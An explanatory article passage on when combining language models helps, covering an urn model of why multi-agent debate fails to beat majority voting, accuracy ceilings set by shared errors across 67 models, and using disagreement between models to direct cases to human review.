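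Choi and colleagues explain the result by modelling each copy's belief as an urn of balls. Suppose the urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the copy answers correctly 60% of the time. When it sees the answer of another copy with the same belief, it adds a ball for that answer. The new ball is for the right answer 60% of the time, so the expected share of balls for the right answer stays at 60%. Debate moves some copies towards the right answer and others away from it, but average accuracy doesn't improve.

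A vote improves accuracy without changing the individual answers. If five independent answers to a yes-or-no question are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. After a debate, the answers are no longer independent, so voting improves accuracy less. This may be why debating first did worse than voting straight away.

In the urn model, the copies count each other's answers without judging the arguments. Debate would help if a copy could recognise a correct argument. To estimate how much, Choi and colleagues locked in every correct answer as soon as it appeared, which raised Qwen's accuracy to between 82% and 84%. This method requires knowing the answers in advance. Their practical substitutes, which pulled the copies towards the majority answer, reached about 76%, slightly below a plain vote.

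In one test on medical questions, debate did better than voting (84.2% against 82.4%) when the copies played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. Current models may also judge arguments better than these small ones did.

### When one more model helps

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studied 67 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A system that always outputs one of its members' answers is wrong whenever every member is wrong. If that happens on a fraction β of questions, the system's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β.

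Correlations between pairs of models don't determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are wrong together on a quarter of them. All three never fail together if the number wrong on each question is always zero or two, but they fail together on a quarter of the questions if it is always one or three. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

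A system that chooses among models often falls far short of the share of questions that at least one of them answers correctly. On a difficult multiple-choice test, the best of 15 models was right 85% of the time, and at least one was right 97% of the time. Chen trained several programs to choose a model for each question on an easier mix of tests, where the figures were 92% and 97%. None did reliably better than always using the best single model. The wording of a question was little help in predicting which model would be right when the models disagreed.

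*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar gap. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. The paper concludes that the models collectively know the answers and that correlated errors prevent a vote from selecting them. However, if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The vote may also have done worse than the best model because it gave weaker models equal weight.

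The pipeline can reach the ceiling when it can check answers itself, for example by running code against a complete set of tests or verifying a proof by computer. It can then pick out a correct answer whenever any model produces one, so even a weak model is useful if it sometimes succeeds where the others fail.

Without such a check, a new model can still help locate errors. Suppose a pipeline is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A new model is right in 850, including 30 of the 100 that the pipeline gets wrong. The two disagree in 110 cases, and the pipeline is right in 80 of them. If nothing else distinguishes these cases, the firm should always keep the pipeline's answer, and the new model does not improve accuracy. But if the firm can send cases to a reliable human expert, reviewing the 110 disagreements would correct 30 errors, while reviewing 110 cases at random would correct about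 11.
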